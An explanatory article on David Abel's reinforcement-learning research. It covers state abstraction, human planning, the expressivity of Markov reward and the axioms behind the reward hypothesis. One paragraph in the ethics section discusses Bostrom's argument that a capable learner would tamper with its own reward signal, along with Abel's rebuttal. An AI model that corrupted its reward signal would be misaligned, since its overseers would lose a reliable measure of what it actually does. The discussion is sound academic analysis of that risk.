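# David Abel on the expressivity of Markov reward and on agency in reinforcement learning

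## David Abel's career and his work at Brown on abstraction and human guidance

David Abel is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn to act from observations and numerical rewards. His best-known paper, from 2021, has six co-authors and is about which tasks a reward can express. It won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Since then he has worked largely on defining terms that the field takes for granted, such as agency and learning. In his earlier, more practical research at Brown University, he studied how an agent can work with a simplified model of its world and how a person can steer an agent that is still learning.

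Abel comes from Portland, Oregon, and studied computer science and philosophy at Carleton College. At Brown he took a master's degree in philosophy in 2019, with a thesis on bounded rationality (how an agent with limited time and memory should reason), and a doctorate in computer science in 2020 under Michael Littman. His curriculum vitae also lists a summer at Oxford in 2016, hosted by the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, a post at DeepMind from 2020, and an honorary fellowship at the University of Edinburgh from 2024. His undated website lists him as a senior research scientist on DeepMind's Agency team, while his curriculum vitae lists him as a staff research scientist since 2025. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives only his Edinburgh affiliation, but a byline alone does not show that he has left DeepMind.

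### States, rewards and values

Most of this research uses one mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The environment is everything in the MDP except the reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in a state is the expected sum of the rewards the agent receives by following it from there, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t.

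A robot is either in its dock or in a workshop, and at each step it can stay or switch. Staying gives a reward of 0.2 in the dock and 1 in the workshop, and switching gives 0. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, staying in the workshop forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. For a robot that starts in the dock, the start-state value of never leaving is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the start-state value of switching at once and then staying in the workshop is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it should switch. If γ is 0.1, later rewards count for much less. Never leaving is then worth about 0.22 and switching about 0.11, so the robot should stay in its dock.

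Researchers write Q for the value of taking a single action and behaving optimally afterwards. In the dock, staying has a Q of 0.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3 and switching has a Q of 9. In the workshop, staying has a Q of 10 and switching has a Q of 8.1.

The robot's reward is a Markov reward because it depends only on the latest state and action. A bonus for every third visit to the workshop would not be Markov in this model, because it depends on the history, the sequence of observations and actions so far, and neither state includes a count of visits. In his dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) adopted Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis as a working assumption. The hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. Abel added that it deserved a more thorough philosophical treatment, which he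 and others later attempted.

### What a simpler model costs

Real problems have far more than two states. For a robot that arranges objects, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects, and planning time grows with the number of states. A state abstraction groups many states into fewer. Abel's example is a hiker returning to her tent, who needs to know which side of the river she is on but can ignore the clouds.

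Abel wanted an abstraction to be easy to compute, to make learning or planning faster, and to still allow a near-optimal policy. Any two of these are trivial to get. Leaving every state as it is takes no computation and preserves the optimal policy, but saves no time. Lumping all states together is also easy and makes planning instant, but the agent may lose nearly all the reward it could have earned. Grouping states by their best action gives a small model with no loss of reward, but finding those actions requires solving the whole problem first. The research problem is to achieve all three to a tolerable degree.

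The central early result, from Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman's *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2016), is a bound on the loss. Earlier theory mostly dealt with exact abstraction, which merges states only when they agree perfectly on some quantity, and often no two states do. The 2016 paper lets two states share a group if, for every action, their Q values differ by at most a tolerance ε. Each group's rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages of its members', which gives a smaller MDP. The agent solves this MDP and, in each original state, takes the best action for that state's group.

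How much can it lose? Write φ(s) for the group of state s and Q_abs for the optimal action values in the small MDP. Suppose the agent evaluates its actions with the small model for T steps and with the true model after that, and let e(T) be the largest resulting error. Averaging over a group adds at most ε, and the error from later steps arrives discounted, so e(T) ≤ ε + γ·e(T − 1). Starting from e(0) = 0, the errors build up to at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which gives

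|Q(s, a) − Q_abs(φ(s), a)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

Now let b be the truly best action in s and c the action that the small model ranks first. The model can undervalue b by ε/(1 − γ) and overvalue c by the same amount. The true gap between them is therefore limited:

Q(s, b) − Q(s, c) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

This is the price of one wrong choice with perfect behavior ever after. The agent, however, keeps using the small model and may err again at every step. An error t steps ahead counts for γ^t, and adding up the whole series introduces a second factor of 1/(1 − γ):

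value lost ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

With zero tolerance there is no loss, but the bound is loose. Abel and colleagues scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and ran their experiments at γ = 0.95, where the bound equals 800ε and no policy can collect more than 20, so the theorem guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.025. The dock and the workshop are an example of a bad merger. Their Q values for staying differ by 1.7, so at γ = 0.9 the bound is 340, although no policy can collect more than 10. With equal weights, staying gives an average reward of 0.6 and switching gives 0, so the best policy in the merged model is to stay everywhere, and a robot that starts in the dock collects 2 instead of 9.

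The method often did better than its guarantee. In Upworld, a grid ten cells high and four wide where moving up is always best, the 40 states shrink to 10 with no loss of value. A taxi problem lost no value up to a tolerance of about 0.025, then deteriorated quickly, because the taxi receives no reward once the model drops a distinction needed to reach the goal. In a random MDP with 100 states, no two states were identical, so exact abstraction removed none, but as the tolerance grew, the number of states and the value both fell gradually. A major limitation of all these tests is that the team solved each problem completely before grouping its states, so the experiments show how much compression is possible but not how a learner would find it. The paper also bounds the loss for three other grouping rules, one of which compares rewards and transitions directly. Abel later noted that Taïga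 and colleagues had found a mistake in the proof for that rule and improved its bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

Several papers followed on how to find good abstractions. Work from 2018 on lifelong learning, in which an agent faces a series of related tasks, showed how many solved tasks are enough to compute an abstraction that will probably work for later ones. In 2019 Abel and others treated state abstraction as lossy compression of an expert's behavior, with one parameter that sets how much performance to give up for a smaller model. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) continues this line of research and cites his work.

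Actions can also be abstracted into multi-step behaviors called options, such as "go to the bridge". Yuu Jinnai, with Abel, George Konidaris and others, proved in 2019 that choosing the options that minimize planning time is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. A companion paper presented options that help an exploring agent reach every part of its environment sooner. A 2020 paper led by Khimya Khetarpal developed a theory of affordances, the actions that can achieve an intended effect in a given state, so that an agent can ignore other actions when planning.

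At Brown, Abel also worked on planning experiments in the game Minecraft, a learning controller for solar panels, and a study of planners that overfit to an inaccurate model. He released simple_rl, a Python library for reproducible experiments, and published his notes from the field's conferences.

### How people simplify a maze

If abstraction is as useful as this theory suggests, people presumably do something like it. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea and was published in *Nature* in 2022. Mark Ho, a psychologist, was the first author.

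Their model lets a planner choose which facts about a task to consider. In a maze, each obstacle counts as one fact, namely that moving there is blocked. A "construal" is a subset of these facts. Its value is the utility of the resulting plan when carried out in the real maze, minus one point for each obstacle considered. Each step also loses a point, so an obstacle is worth considering roughly when ignoring it would add more than one step. Unlike the grouping of states in the 2016 paper, this approach keeps every position in the maze and simplifies the planner's model of what happens in them.

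In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated their awareness of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. The researchers divided the 84 obstacles by whether the model's probability of including them was above or below 0.5. This division predicted which obstacles people reported noticing (χ² = 23.03, with a conventionally large effect size of 0.52).

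Self-reported awareness is subjective, so a further experiment with 78 people tested memory. Participants saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. Some obstacles in these mazes mattered to the plan but lay far from the best route, so the experiment could distinguish the theory from the simpler idea that people remember what they pass. The model predicted both participants' accuracy and their confidence.

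To test whether people simply remembered obstacles that were visually striking or that they had moved past, Ho and colleagues had 88 new participants look at the same patterns without planning, and another 80 follow a trail of breadcrumbs along earlier participants' routes. When they accounted for these groups' answers, the model's coefficient fell only from 0.648 to 0.58 for accuracy, but from 0.104 to 0.039 for confidence. Perception and movement therefore explain a good part of how sure people felt, but little of what they got right. In another version, people had to hover with a mouse to reveal obstacles, and the model predicted where they looked and for how long. Compared with ten rival predictors, the model was always one of the two whose removal worsened the fit most.

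The study does not explain how people find a good construal. To generate predictions, the team's program tried every subset of obstacles and solved the maze for each, which takes more computation than simplifying saves. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, propose that people begin simulating with very little, use the simulation to decide where to look, and add an object only when they see that it matters.

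### Learning what is ethical by asking

Two papers from 2016 and 2017 address what an agent should learn from people, rather than what it should ignore. Both predate the language models that now dominate the subject and are mainly of historical interest.

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed modeling ethical decisions as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent has incomplete information about the state and must act on its beliefs. The hidden part of the state includes a single "true" ethical utility function, which the agent learns about through human answers, demonstrations or feedback. The agent's beliefs about its objective change, but the objective itself does not, so the agent cannot make that objective easier to satisfy by avoiding information.

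The first example, Cake or Death, comes from Stuart Armstrong. An agent believes there is a 50% chance that baking cakes is ethical and a 50% chance that killing people is. It can bake a cake, which is worth 1 if baking is right; kill three people, which is worth 3 if killing is right; or first ask which is right, with no penalty. Baking without asking has an expected value of 0.5, and killing without asking has an expected value of 1.5. Asking and then doing the right thing is worth 1 or 3 with equal probability, or 2 on average, so the agent asks.

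In the second example, Burning Room, a robot must fetch an object and does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. The paper concludes that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire, but its figures support this only for some of the robot's beliefs about what the owner prefers. Asking carries a penalty of 0.5 and leads to a value of 5.7 or 6.5, depending on the answer, while taking the long, safe route without asking is worth 5.7. If both answers are equally likely, asking yields at most 5.6, so the robot should take the long route without asking.

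Abel and colleagues also answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that a sufficiently clever reinforcement learner would tamper with its own reward signal. They replied that this is true of an agent that maximizes the rewards it observes. An agent that knows its reward function judges plans by that function, so it sees no gain in corrupting the signal. The reply is fair, but it assumes the hard part, which is that the agent has the right function or clues that reliably reveal it. In both of the paper's examples, the agent gets a truthful and complete answer when it asks a question. The paper's open problems include who should teach the agent, how to settle conflicts between teachers, and how to solve such models at any realistic size.

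Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, say the proposal has a clear moral standard, since the ethical utility function gives words like "right" something to apply to. They object that Cake or Death makes killing three people the morally best act in one of its states, and that the agent's good conduct is only a by-product of maximizing expected reward. The example is certainly odd. The second objection is weaker, because in this model the reward *is* the ethical utility.

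### Guidance from outside the agent

The second paper grew out of the collaboration with Evans. Many methods for teaching a learning agent depend on the agent's internal workings. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) looked for a scheme that would work with any agent and let the human treat it as a black box. They placed a "protocol program" between the agent and the environment. The program receives each state and reward, may consult the human and the agent, and decides which action to send to the environment.

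Familiar techniques become short programs of this kind:

- **Reward shaping.** The program adds a bonus to each reward before passing it on. A well-known form of bonus, γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ here scores how promising a state is, speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.
- **Training in simulation.** The program connects the agent to a simulator until the human judges it ready, and then to the real environment.
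- **Action pruning.** When the agent attempts a forbidden action, the program blocks it, reports that the state has not changed and delivers a bad reward. The agent cannot tell whether the world or a person stopped it.

A program can also alter the states that the agent sees, which makes any state abstraction a form of guidance.

The team tested pruning in two experiments. In Catcher, a simplified Pong, they added a heavy penalty for moving the paddle too fast and let the program block such moves. Over 16 trials of 400,000 actions, an unprotected agent eventually learned to slow down and nearly caught up with the protected one, but its total return was about five times worse. The other experiment used a taxi carrying one passenger on a 10 × 10 grid. The program refused any attempt to drop the passenger at the wrong place, with a penalty of 0.01. This helped a standard Q-learning agent, but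 it helped R-MAX, an algorithm that explores systematically, far more. R-MAX effectively solved the task within a few episodes. In both experiments a hand-written rule did the blocking instead of a human, so the results are little evidence of whether a person could keep up or would notice a danger in time.

The paper's Remark 3 covers the case where the human's knowledge is imperfect, but the person can estimate the Q value of every action to within β. The program keeps an action only if its estimated value is within 2β of the highest estimate in that state.

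The best action always survives because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high, so it can trail the top estimate by at most 2β. Any surviving action has a true value at most 4β below the best, since its estimate may be β too high and 2β below the top estimate, and the best action's estimate may be β too low. Both results are useful because they hold for any learner.

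The formal statement is stronger, however, and puts the value of the agent's whole policy at most 4β below optimal. That does not follow, because Q measures one action followed by optimal behavior, and the agent may repeat its mistake. Consider a single state with two actions that give rewards of 1 and 0.6, with γ at 0.9 and β at 0.1. The true Q values are 10 and 9.6. A human who estimates them at 9.9 and 9.7 is within the allowed error, and the program keeps both actions, since the estimates differ by exactly 2β. An agent that always picks the worse action gets a discounted return of 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is 4 below optimal, while the inequality allows only 0.4. Summing the repeated errors, as at the end of the proof in the 2016 abstraction paper, gives the correct limit for a policy, 4β/(1 − γ).

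Human guidance has since mainly taken a different form. Knoks and Slavkovik describe training or feedback from people as the standard way to make reinforcement learners behave morally, and cite the view that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is becoming dominant. In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's outputs, and developers fit a reward model to those judgments and use it to train the original model. A Google DeepMind job advertisement that closed in March 2026 lists RLHF among the frontier methods for training language models, along with variants that take their reward from another AI's feedback or from automatic checks of the answer. In the 2017 paper's terms, RLHF manipulates the reward but not the actions, and a learned model takes the human's place. Knoks and Slavkovik note as weaknesses that the trained behavior may not carry over to new environments, and that the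 agent can offer no justification for a decision except that it maximized its reward.

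## Which tasks a Markov reward function can express

Abel assumed the reward hypothesis in his dissertation. A year later, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), he and six colleagues, including Dabney, tested a narrower version that allows a definite answer. They asked whether a Markov reward function can always express the task a designer chooses, and proved that it sometimes cannot. They also gave an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists.

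### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

The paper describes a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learning agent, Bob, who maximizes whatever reward he receives. Alice has to turn her task into a reward function for Bob. This setup separates what a task is from how to convey it. If a task were simply a reward function, reward could trivially express every task, so Alice needs some other way to specify what she wants.

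The paper defines three kinds of task that Alice can set, all for a known environment with finitely many states and actions. A set of acceptable policies, or SOAP, contains the good policies, and all others count as bad. An example from the lecture slides *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) is "Reach the goal in less than 10 steps in expectation". A policy ordering ranks policies more finely. Alice might call some great, some good and some forbidden, and leave the rest unranked. A trajectory ordering ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, Alice could ask Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal within twenty.

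A reward function expresses a policy ordering if the policies' start-state values fall in Alice's order. It expresses a trajectory ordering if the trajectories' discounted returns do. The condition for expressing a SOAP has two versions. In the equal version, every good policy must be optimal and every bad policy must be worse. In the range version, the good policies may differ in value, as long as the worst of them has a higher value than every bad one. The authors treat the equal version as standard because it is a policy ordering with two ranks.

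### A task with two buttons

The central counterexample has only two states and two actions. A robot presses button 1 or button 2 in each of two rooms, and it alternates between the rooms whichever button it presses. Under policy 12, the robot presses button 1 in the first room and button 2 in the second. The other policies are 11, 21 and 22. Alice wants a different button pressed in each room, so the good policies are 12 and 21. This pattern is called XOR, or "exclusive or".

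With γ at 0.9, the robot's visits to the first room have a total discounted weight of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, and its visits to the second room have a weight of about 4.74. Writing R(room, button) for the reward, the two good policies are worth

V(12) = 5.26 R(first, 1) + 4.74 R(second, 2)

V(21) = 5.26 R(first, 2) + 4.74 R(second, 1).

Their sum contains each of the four rewards once, with its room's weight. The sum for the two bad policies contains exactly the same terms, so

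V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22).

If both good policies had higher values than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right. Therefore, no reward function can express the task, even in the range version.

Because of the same equation, the range version can express some tasks that the equal version cannot. Suppose Alice accepts every policy except 22. A reward of 1 for button 1 and 0 for button 2 gives 11 a value of 10, the mixed policies about 5.26 and 4.74, and 22 a value of 0, which satisfies the range version. No reward can satisfy the equal version, because if 11, 12 and 21 have the same value, then by the equation 22 must have that value too. Of the 15 possible SOAPs in this environment, 9 are expressible in the equal version and 13 in the range version. The two that neither version can express are "press different buttons" and "press the same button in both rooms".

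The task remains inexpressible even if the buttons also affect where the robot goes, though the argument from the sum no longer works. If a policy is not optimal in some state, changing its action in one state can raise its value there without lowering it anywhere else. Changing one action of 12 or 21 produces 11 or 22. So if either good policy is not optimal in some room, a bad policy does at least as well from the start. If both good policies are optimal in both rooms, then both buttons are optimal in each room and all four policies tie. Abel and colleagues note that no choice of transition probabilities or discount factor makes the task expressible.

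This example is enough to prove the paper's main result, Theorem 4.1. For each of the three task types, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward function can express in that environment. A SOAP is already a policy ordering, so the example covers both types, and the same sum works for trajectory orderings on two-step sequences.

In their 2026 paper on goals, Abel and Ho informally restate the theorem as the claim that any finite environment has an inexpressible SOAP. This stronger claim is false when the environment has only one state, because a policy is then a single choice of action and Alice can assign reward 1 to the good actions and 0 to the others. It is true when there are at least two states and two actions, because Alice can pose the button task on any two states and fix the actions everywhere else.

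### Directions on a grid and states nobody visits

The paper's example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction. The state is the robot's position, and the four good policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. In a 2025 interview on the TalkRL podcast, Abel explained that a reward for moving left would have to depend on what the agent had already done and was going to do.

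Abel's explanation holds in full if the robot might start in any cell, because all four directions must then be optimal in every cell, which makes a zigzag optimal too. It doesn't fully hold if the robot always starts in the same cell and never slips. A good policy then takes the robot to the right of its start only by always moving right, so Alice can penalize every other move there, and she can do the same for the other three directions. The only bad policies that escape a penalty are those that go straight but would turn in some cell the robot never reaches.

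A blog post of the same title by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) gives a clearer example. A robot starts in the corner of a grid with an obstacle in the middle and should go all the way around, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Both routes pass through the same cells, so both directions must be optimal in every cell. A robot that steps clockwise and back forever then earns as much as one that completes the circuit.

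The other kind of counterexample involves states that the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in an unreachable state earn the same rewards and have the same start-state value, so Alice cannot use a reward function to make one good and the other bad. In the interview, Abel gives the example of a policy that would push a big red button in a state it never enters.

### Computing the reward

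Alice can use the paper's algorithm to tell whether a suitable reward exists for a given environment and SOAP. The algorithm turns the question into a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer maximizes a quantity subject to linear constraints.

It relies on the fact used in the button example, that a policy's value is linear in the rewards. For each policy, let ρ(s, a) be the total discounted probability of being in state s and taking action a:

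ρ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

The start-state value is then the sum of R(s, a) · ρ(s, a) over all states and actions. The algorithm computes ρ for every good policy and for the "fringe", the bad policies that differ from some good policy in exactly one state. It then looks for the rewards that make ε as large as possible while giving all good policies the same value and every fringe policy a value at least ε lower. If the largest ε is positive, those rewards express the task, and if it is zero, no reward function can. For the range version, the algorithm drops the requirement that good policies have equal value and requires every good policy to beat every fringe policy by at least ε.

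The robot with the dock and the workshop is a small example, again with γ at 0.9. Alice's only good policy is to switch from the dock to the workshop and stay there. Its ρ is 1 for switching in the dock and 9 for staying in the workshop. The fringe contains two policies. One never leaves the dock, so its ρ is 10 for staying there. The other switches at every step, so its ρ is about 5.26 for switching in the dock and 4.74 for switching in the workshop. The rewards need limits because doubling them would otherwise double the margin. If they must lie between −1 and 1, the best solution gives a reward of 1 for staying in the workshop and −1 for everything else. The good policy then has a value of −1 + 9 = 8 and both fringe policies have a value of −10, so the margin is 18.

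The program needs no constraints for bad policies beyond the fringe, such as staying in the dock but leaving the workshop. Any bad policy can be changed one action at a time until it is optimal, without its value ever dropping. When the constraints hold, all optimal policies are good, so the last bad policy in this sequence must be in the fringe. That fringe policy is at least as valuable as the starting policy, and every good policy is more valuable than both.

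The authors prove that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, as do similar ones for the other two task types. The time depends on the number of states and actions and on the length of Alice's description, which can itself be enormous. A 10 × 10 grid with four moves has 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰, and a SOAP could contain half of them. The algorithm is fast for a short list of policies, but not for every task that Alice could state in a short sentence. (The proof says that the fringe has at most as many policies as there are good policies times actions. It should also multiply by the number of states, but the result is still polynomial.)

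Speed also depends on allowing rewards to be any real numbers. If every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether a policy ordering is expressible is NP-hard. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in an environment where one action leads at random to one of several final states. Each variable has a "true" and a "false" final state, and the ordering requires exactly one of them to have reward 1. Further comparisons encode the puzzle's clauses by requiring that at least one of three chosen final states has reward 1, or that at least one has reward 0.

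### One reward for several environments

If Alice is unsure which environment Bob will face, she can combine the constraints from all the candidate environments into one linear program, provided they share states and actions. Solving it finds a common reward function if one exists. But a task can be expressible in each environment separately even when no single reward function works in all of them.

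Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments in which the actions have opposite effects. Bob begins in one of two states with equal probability and should take action 1 in the first and action 2 in the second. Doing so makes him settle in the first state in one environment and in the second state in the other. A reward that depends only on the state must favor one state over the other. The example no longer works if rewards may depend on actions, since Alice can then reward the right action in each state.

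The authors suspected that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, and the button robot is an example for policy orderings. Suppose policy 11 is best, 12 and 21 tie, and 22 is worst. If the robot alternates between the rooms, the tie requires the bonus for button 1 in the first room to be 0.9 times the bonus in the second. If the robot moves to the second room after one step and stays there, the first bonus must be 9 times the second. No reward that depends only on states and actions can meet both requirements.

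### How often reward fails

The team ran two experiments, both on SOAPs. In the first, they ran the algorithm on 200 random SOAPs for each data point, typically in an environment with four states, three actions and random transition probabilities. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of good policies and how much the good policies differed from one another.

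The fraction of expressible SOAPs was below one in nearly all cases. It was higher in the range version than in the equal version, and it fell as the number of good policies grew. It fell most clearly as the good policies became more different from one another, although the authors warn that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

If every policy visits every state, the button argument implies that two policies can form an expressible SOAP only if they differ in a single state. Otherwise, some mixture of the two does at least as well as one of them. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies. Of the 80 that can be paired with a given policy, 8 differ from it in one state, so a random pair is expressible only 10% of the time.

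The authors take the experiment as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived cases. This is true of SOAPs in general, but a random collection of policies is rarely one that anyone would want. The experiment does not show whether sensible tasks are expressible far more often than random ones, or less often.

The second experiment tested whether a computed reward is useful for learning. It used a small grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, with a flag worth +1 and a fire worth −1. With probability 0.35, the agent slips and moves at a right angle to the direction it chose. The SOAP contained two extremely cautious policies. In the cells next to the fire, they choose the safe action, at a right angle to the way forward, and rely on a slip to make progress. Using Q-learning, the team compared the algorithm's reward with the usual one over 50 runs of 250 episodes each, and measured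 how closely the learned policy matched either of the two good ones.

With the computed reward, the agent quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward, it ended slightly short of a perfect match. As the authors acknowledge, this does not make the usual reward worse, because the two rewards convey different objectives and the score measures only one of them. Alice had to supply two complete solutions before the program could compute a reward. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from such a reward, but not that this is a practical way to design one.

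### Assumptions and repairs

Abel and colleagues list six assumptions. Rewards are Markov and deterministic, policies are deterministic, and the environment is finite. The discount factor is part of the environment, so Alice cannot choose it. They ignore how rewards affect the course of learning. They judge whether a reward expresses a task by start-state value, or by return for trajectories.

Some of these assumptions matter little to the main result. The button task is inexpressible for every discount factor, whether good policies must beat bad ones from every state or only from the start. The Markov assumption matters much more. If the robot on the grid remembers its last move, Alice can reward it for repeating that move. Abel acknowledged in the TalkRL interview that a reward based on history, or a state that includes more of the past, would make the same-direction task expressible.

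The paper's defense of the assumption is partly practical. In a shorter version, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (2022), Abel, Dabney and colleagues point out that Markov rewards are standard in the field, and that the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that a reward defined on all of them may be a poor target for learning. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), which Abel wrote with Bowling, Martin and colleagues, shows that a history-based reward can represent any preferences that satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, but computing it may require a complete memory of the past. The extended abstract also suggests that the negative result can be useful, because when the algorithm finds no reward, Alice learns that her description of the state may be missing something the task needs.

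A richer state can make a particular task expressible, but the theorem still applies to the enlarged environment. That environment has at least two states and two actions, so it has inexpressible SOAPs of its own.

Alice can also keep the state as it is and use several rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) counts a policy as acceptable if its value under each reward reaches a set threshold. Two rewards are enough for the button task. One gives 1 for each press of button 2 and has a threshold of 2, and the other gives −1 for each press and has a threshold of −8. A policy is then acceptable if its discounted number of presses of button 2 is between 2 and 8. That number is about 4.74 or 5.26 for the good policies and 0 or 10 for the bad ones.

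Miura proves that this method can express any SOAP in which no good policy has exactly the same ρ as a bad one. This condition rules out SOAPs where a good and a bad policy differ only in states the agent can't reach. The result confirms that using a single number as the reward was the obstacle. The method never needs more rewards than there are bad policies, but a large grid has an enormous number of those. With this method, Bob has to satisfy several constraints instead of maximizing one sum.

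Abel said in the TalkRL interview that he had heard a blunter objection a couple of times when presenting the work, which is that nobody cares about these tasks. He thought there was "something fair about that", but that knowing such examples exist was still valuable. He was more cautious about the case of unreachable states, which he called a counterexample to the way the team had chosen to define success. Bowling and colleagues likewise use this case to show that defining goals by behavior can lead to unsatisfying conclusions.

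The objection seems right for unreachable states. If Bob has any chance of reaching the red button, the two policies differ in value and Alice can penalize pressing it. If he has no chance, she loses nothing by treating the two policies as equal.

The button task and the grid circuit are harder to dismiss, because the bad policies there really do behave badly. But Alice has a simple solution that is easy to miss from the definition of a SOAP. She can pick one good policy and give a reward of 1 for each action it takes and 0 for any other. Bob will then do the task, pressing different buttons or completing the circuit. However, she cannot use a Markov reward to leave the choice between the good policies to Bob. That matters if she does not know which one will be easier for him to learn, or if she wants the reward to describe her goal and not just one way of achieving it.

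## What goals must satisfy for reward to represent them

The 2021 theorem proves that some tasks have no Markov reward, but it does not identify what the other tasks have in common. In 2023, Bowling and colleagues took up that question for the reward hypothesis as a whole, which Sutton had stated in 2004. If intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy defined it, and if every goal amounts to maximizing reward, as the hypothesis claims, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Bowling and colleagues work out which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it.

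### Goals as preferences over histories

In their account, a goal is a set of preferences between histories. Each step of a history, called a transition, consists of an observation and the action that follows it. Because the world and the agent can both be random, the preferences also cover probability distributions over histories, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. Unlike a SOAP, such a goal does not refer to any particular environment. Alice can prefer histories in which a parcel arrives on time without knowing which streets Bob will have to drive through.

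Alice also needs a way to compare policies that run forever. The paper assumes that she prefers one policy to another if, from some step onward, she always prefers the distribution of histories that the first policy has produced so far. A policy can therefore start badly, say by spending an hour charging a battery, and still be the better one. This rule leaves some pairs unranked. For example, one policy might earn 2 coins on every odd day, while another earns 1 coin on the first day and 2 on every even day. Their running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4, … and 1, 3, 3, 5, …, so the lead changes every day.

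This assumption also removes the red-button counterexample, because two policies that produce the same histories count as equally good.

### Four axioms of rational choice

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between uncertain outcomes satisfy four axioms exactly when a utility function represents them, meaning that the preferred distribution always has the higher expected utility. Each axiom excludes some goals that people might plausibly have.

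Completeness requires Alice to rank any two distributions or be indifferent between them. Indifference is a judgment, unlike being unable to compare them. If she is indifferent between an apple and a banana, adding a coin to the apple should make her choose it. If she cannot compare a gain in justice with a gain in mercy, her preferences are incomplete, and slightly increasing one of the gains may not make her choose it.

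Transitivity requires that if Alice prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. A sensible-looking rule can break this. Suppose Bob should take the safer of two routes when their times differ by at most a minute, and the faster one otherwise. Three routes take 10, 11 and 12 minutes, and each slower route is safer than the faster ones. Under this rule, the 11-minute route beats the 10-minute one, the 12-minute route beats the 11-minute one, and the 10-minute route beats the 12-minute one.

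Independence means that mixing two options with the same third outcome, in the same proportion, must not change which one Alice prefers. Limits on averages can violate this. Suppose Alice wants Bob to deliver as many parcels as possible while averaging at most one collision a day. A careful day brings 2 parcels and no collisions, and a reckless day brings 10 parcels and 2 collisions, so Alice prefers the careful day. If both plans also carry a 50% chance that Bob's battery fails and nothing happens, the careful plan averages 1 parcel and no collisions, while the reckless plan averages 5 parcels and 1 collision. Both are now within the limit, so Alice prefers the reckless plan. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained MDPs, in which an agent maximizes one reward while keeping the expected total of another within limits.

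Attitudes to risk can also violate independence. Someone might prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options. This is a version of the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais.

Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Strict priorities violate this requirement. Suppose that avoiding crashes always comes first, and speed only breaks ties. A is a fast, safe trip, B is a slow, safe trip, and C is a crash. A gamble with any chance of C is worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B.

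### A reward that depends on everything so far

A goal that satisfies these four axioms already has a reward. After a history h, the reward for transition t is the resulting change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

When Bob adds up these rewards, the utilities in the middle cancel, leaving the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one. Maximizing the expected total therefore maximizes expected utility.

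For the same-direction task, Alice could give a history a utility of 1 if all its moves are in the same direction, and 0 otherwise. Bob then gets a reward of −1 the first time he changes direction and 0 for every other move. To compute this reward, he must remember which direction he started in and whether he has already changed it.

### The fifth axiom and the Markov Reward Theorem

A Markov reward cannot depend on such memories, so it needs a further condition. Write (t, A) for the distribution in which transition t comes first, followed by a history drawn from A. Putting t first may shrink the difference in utility between A and B, but only by a factor γ(t) that depends on t alone:

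u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Bowling and colleagues call this temporal γ-indifference. The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a discount that can vary from one transition to another. To state the condition purely in terms of preferences, they rearrange it:

u(t, A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t, B) + γ(t)u(A).

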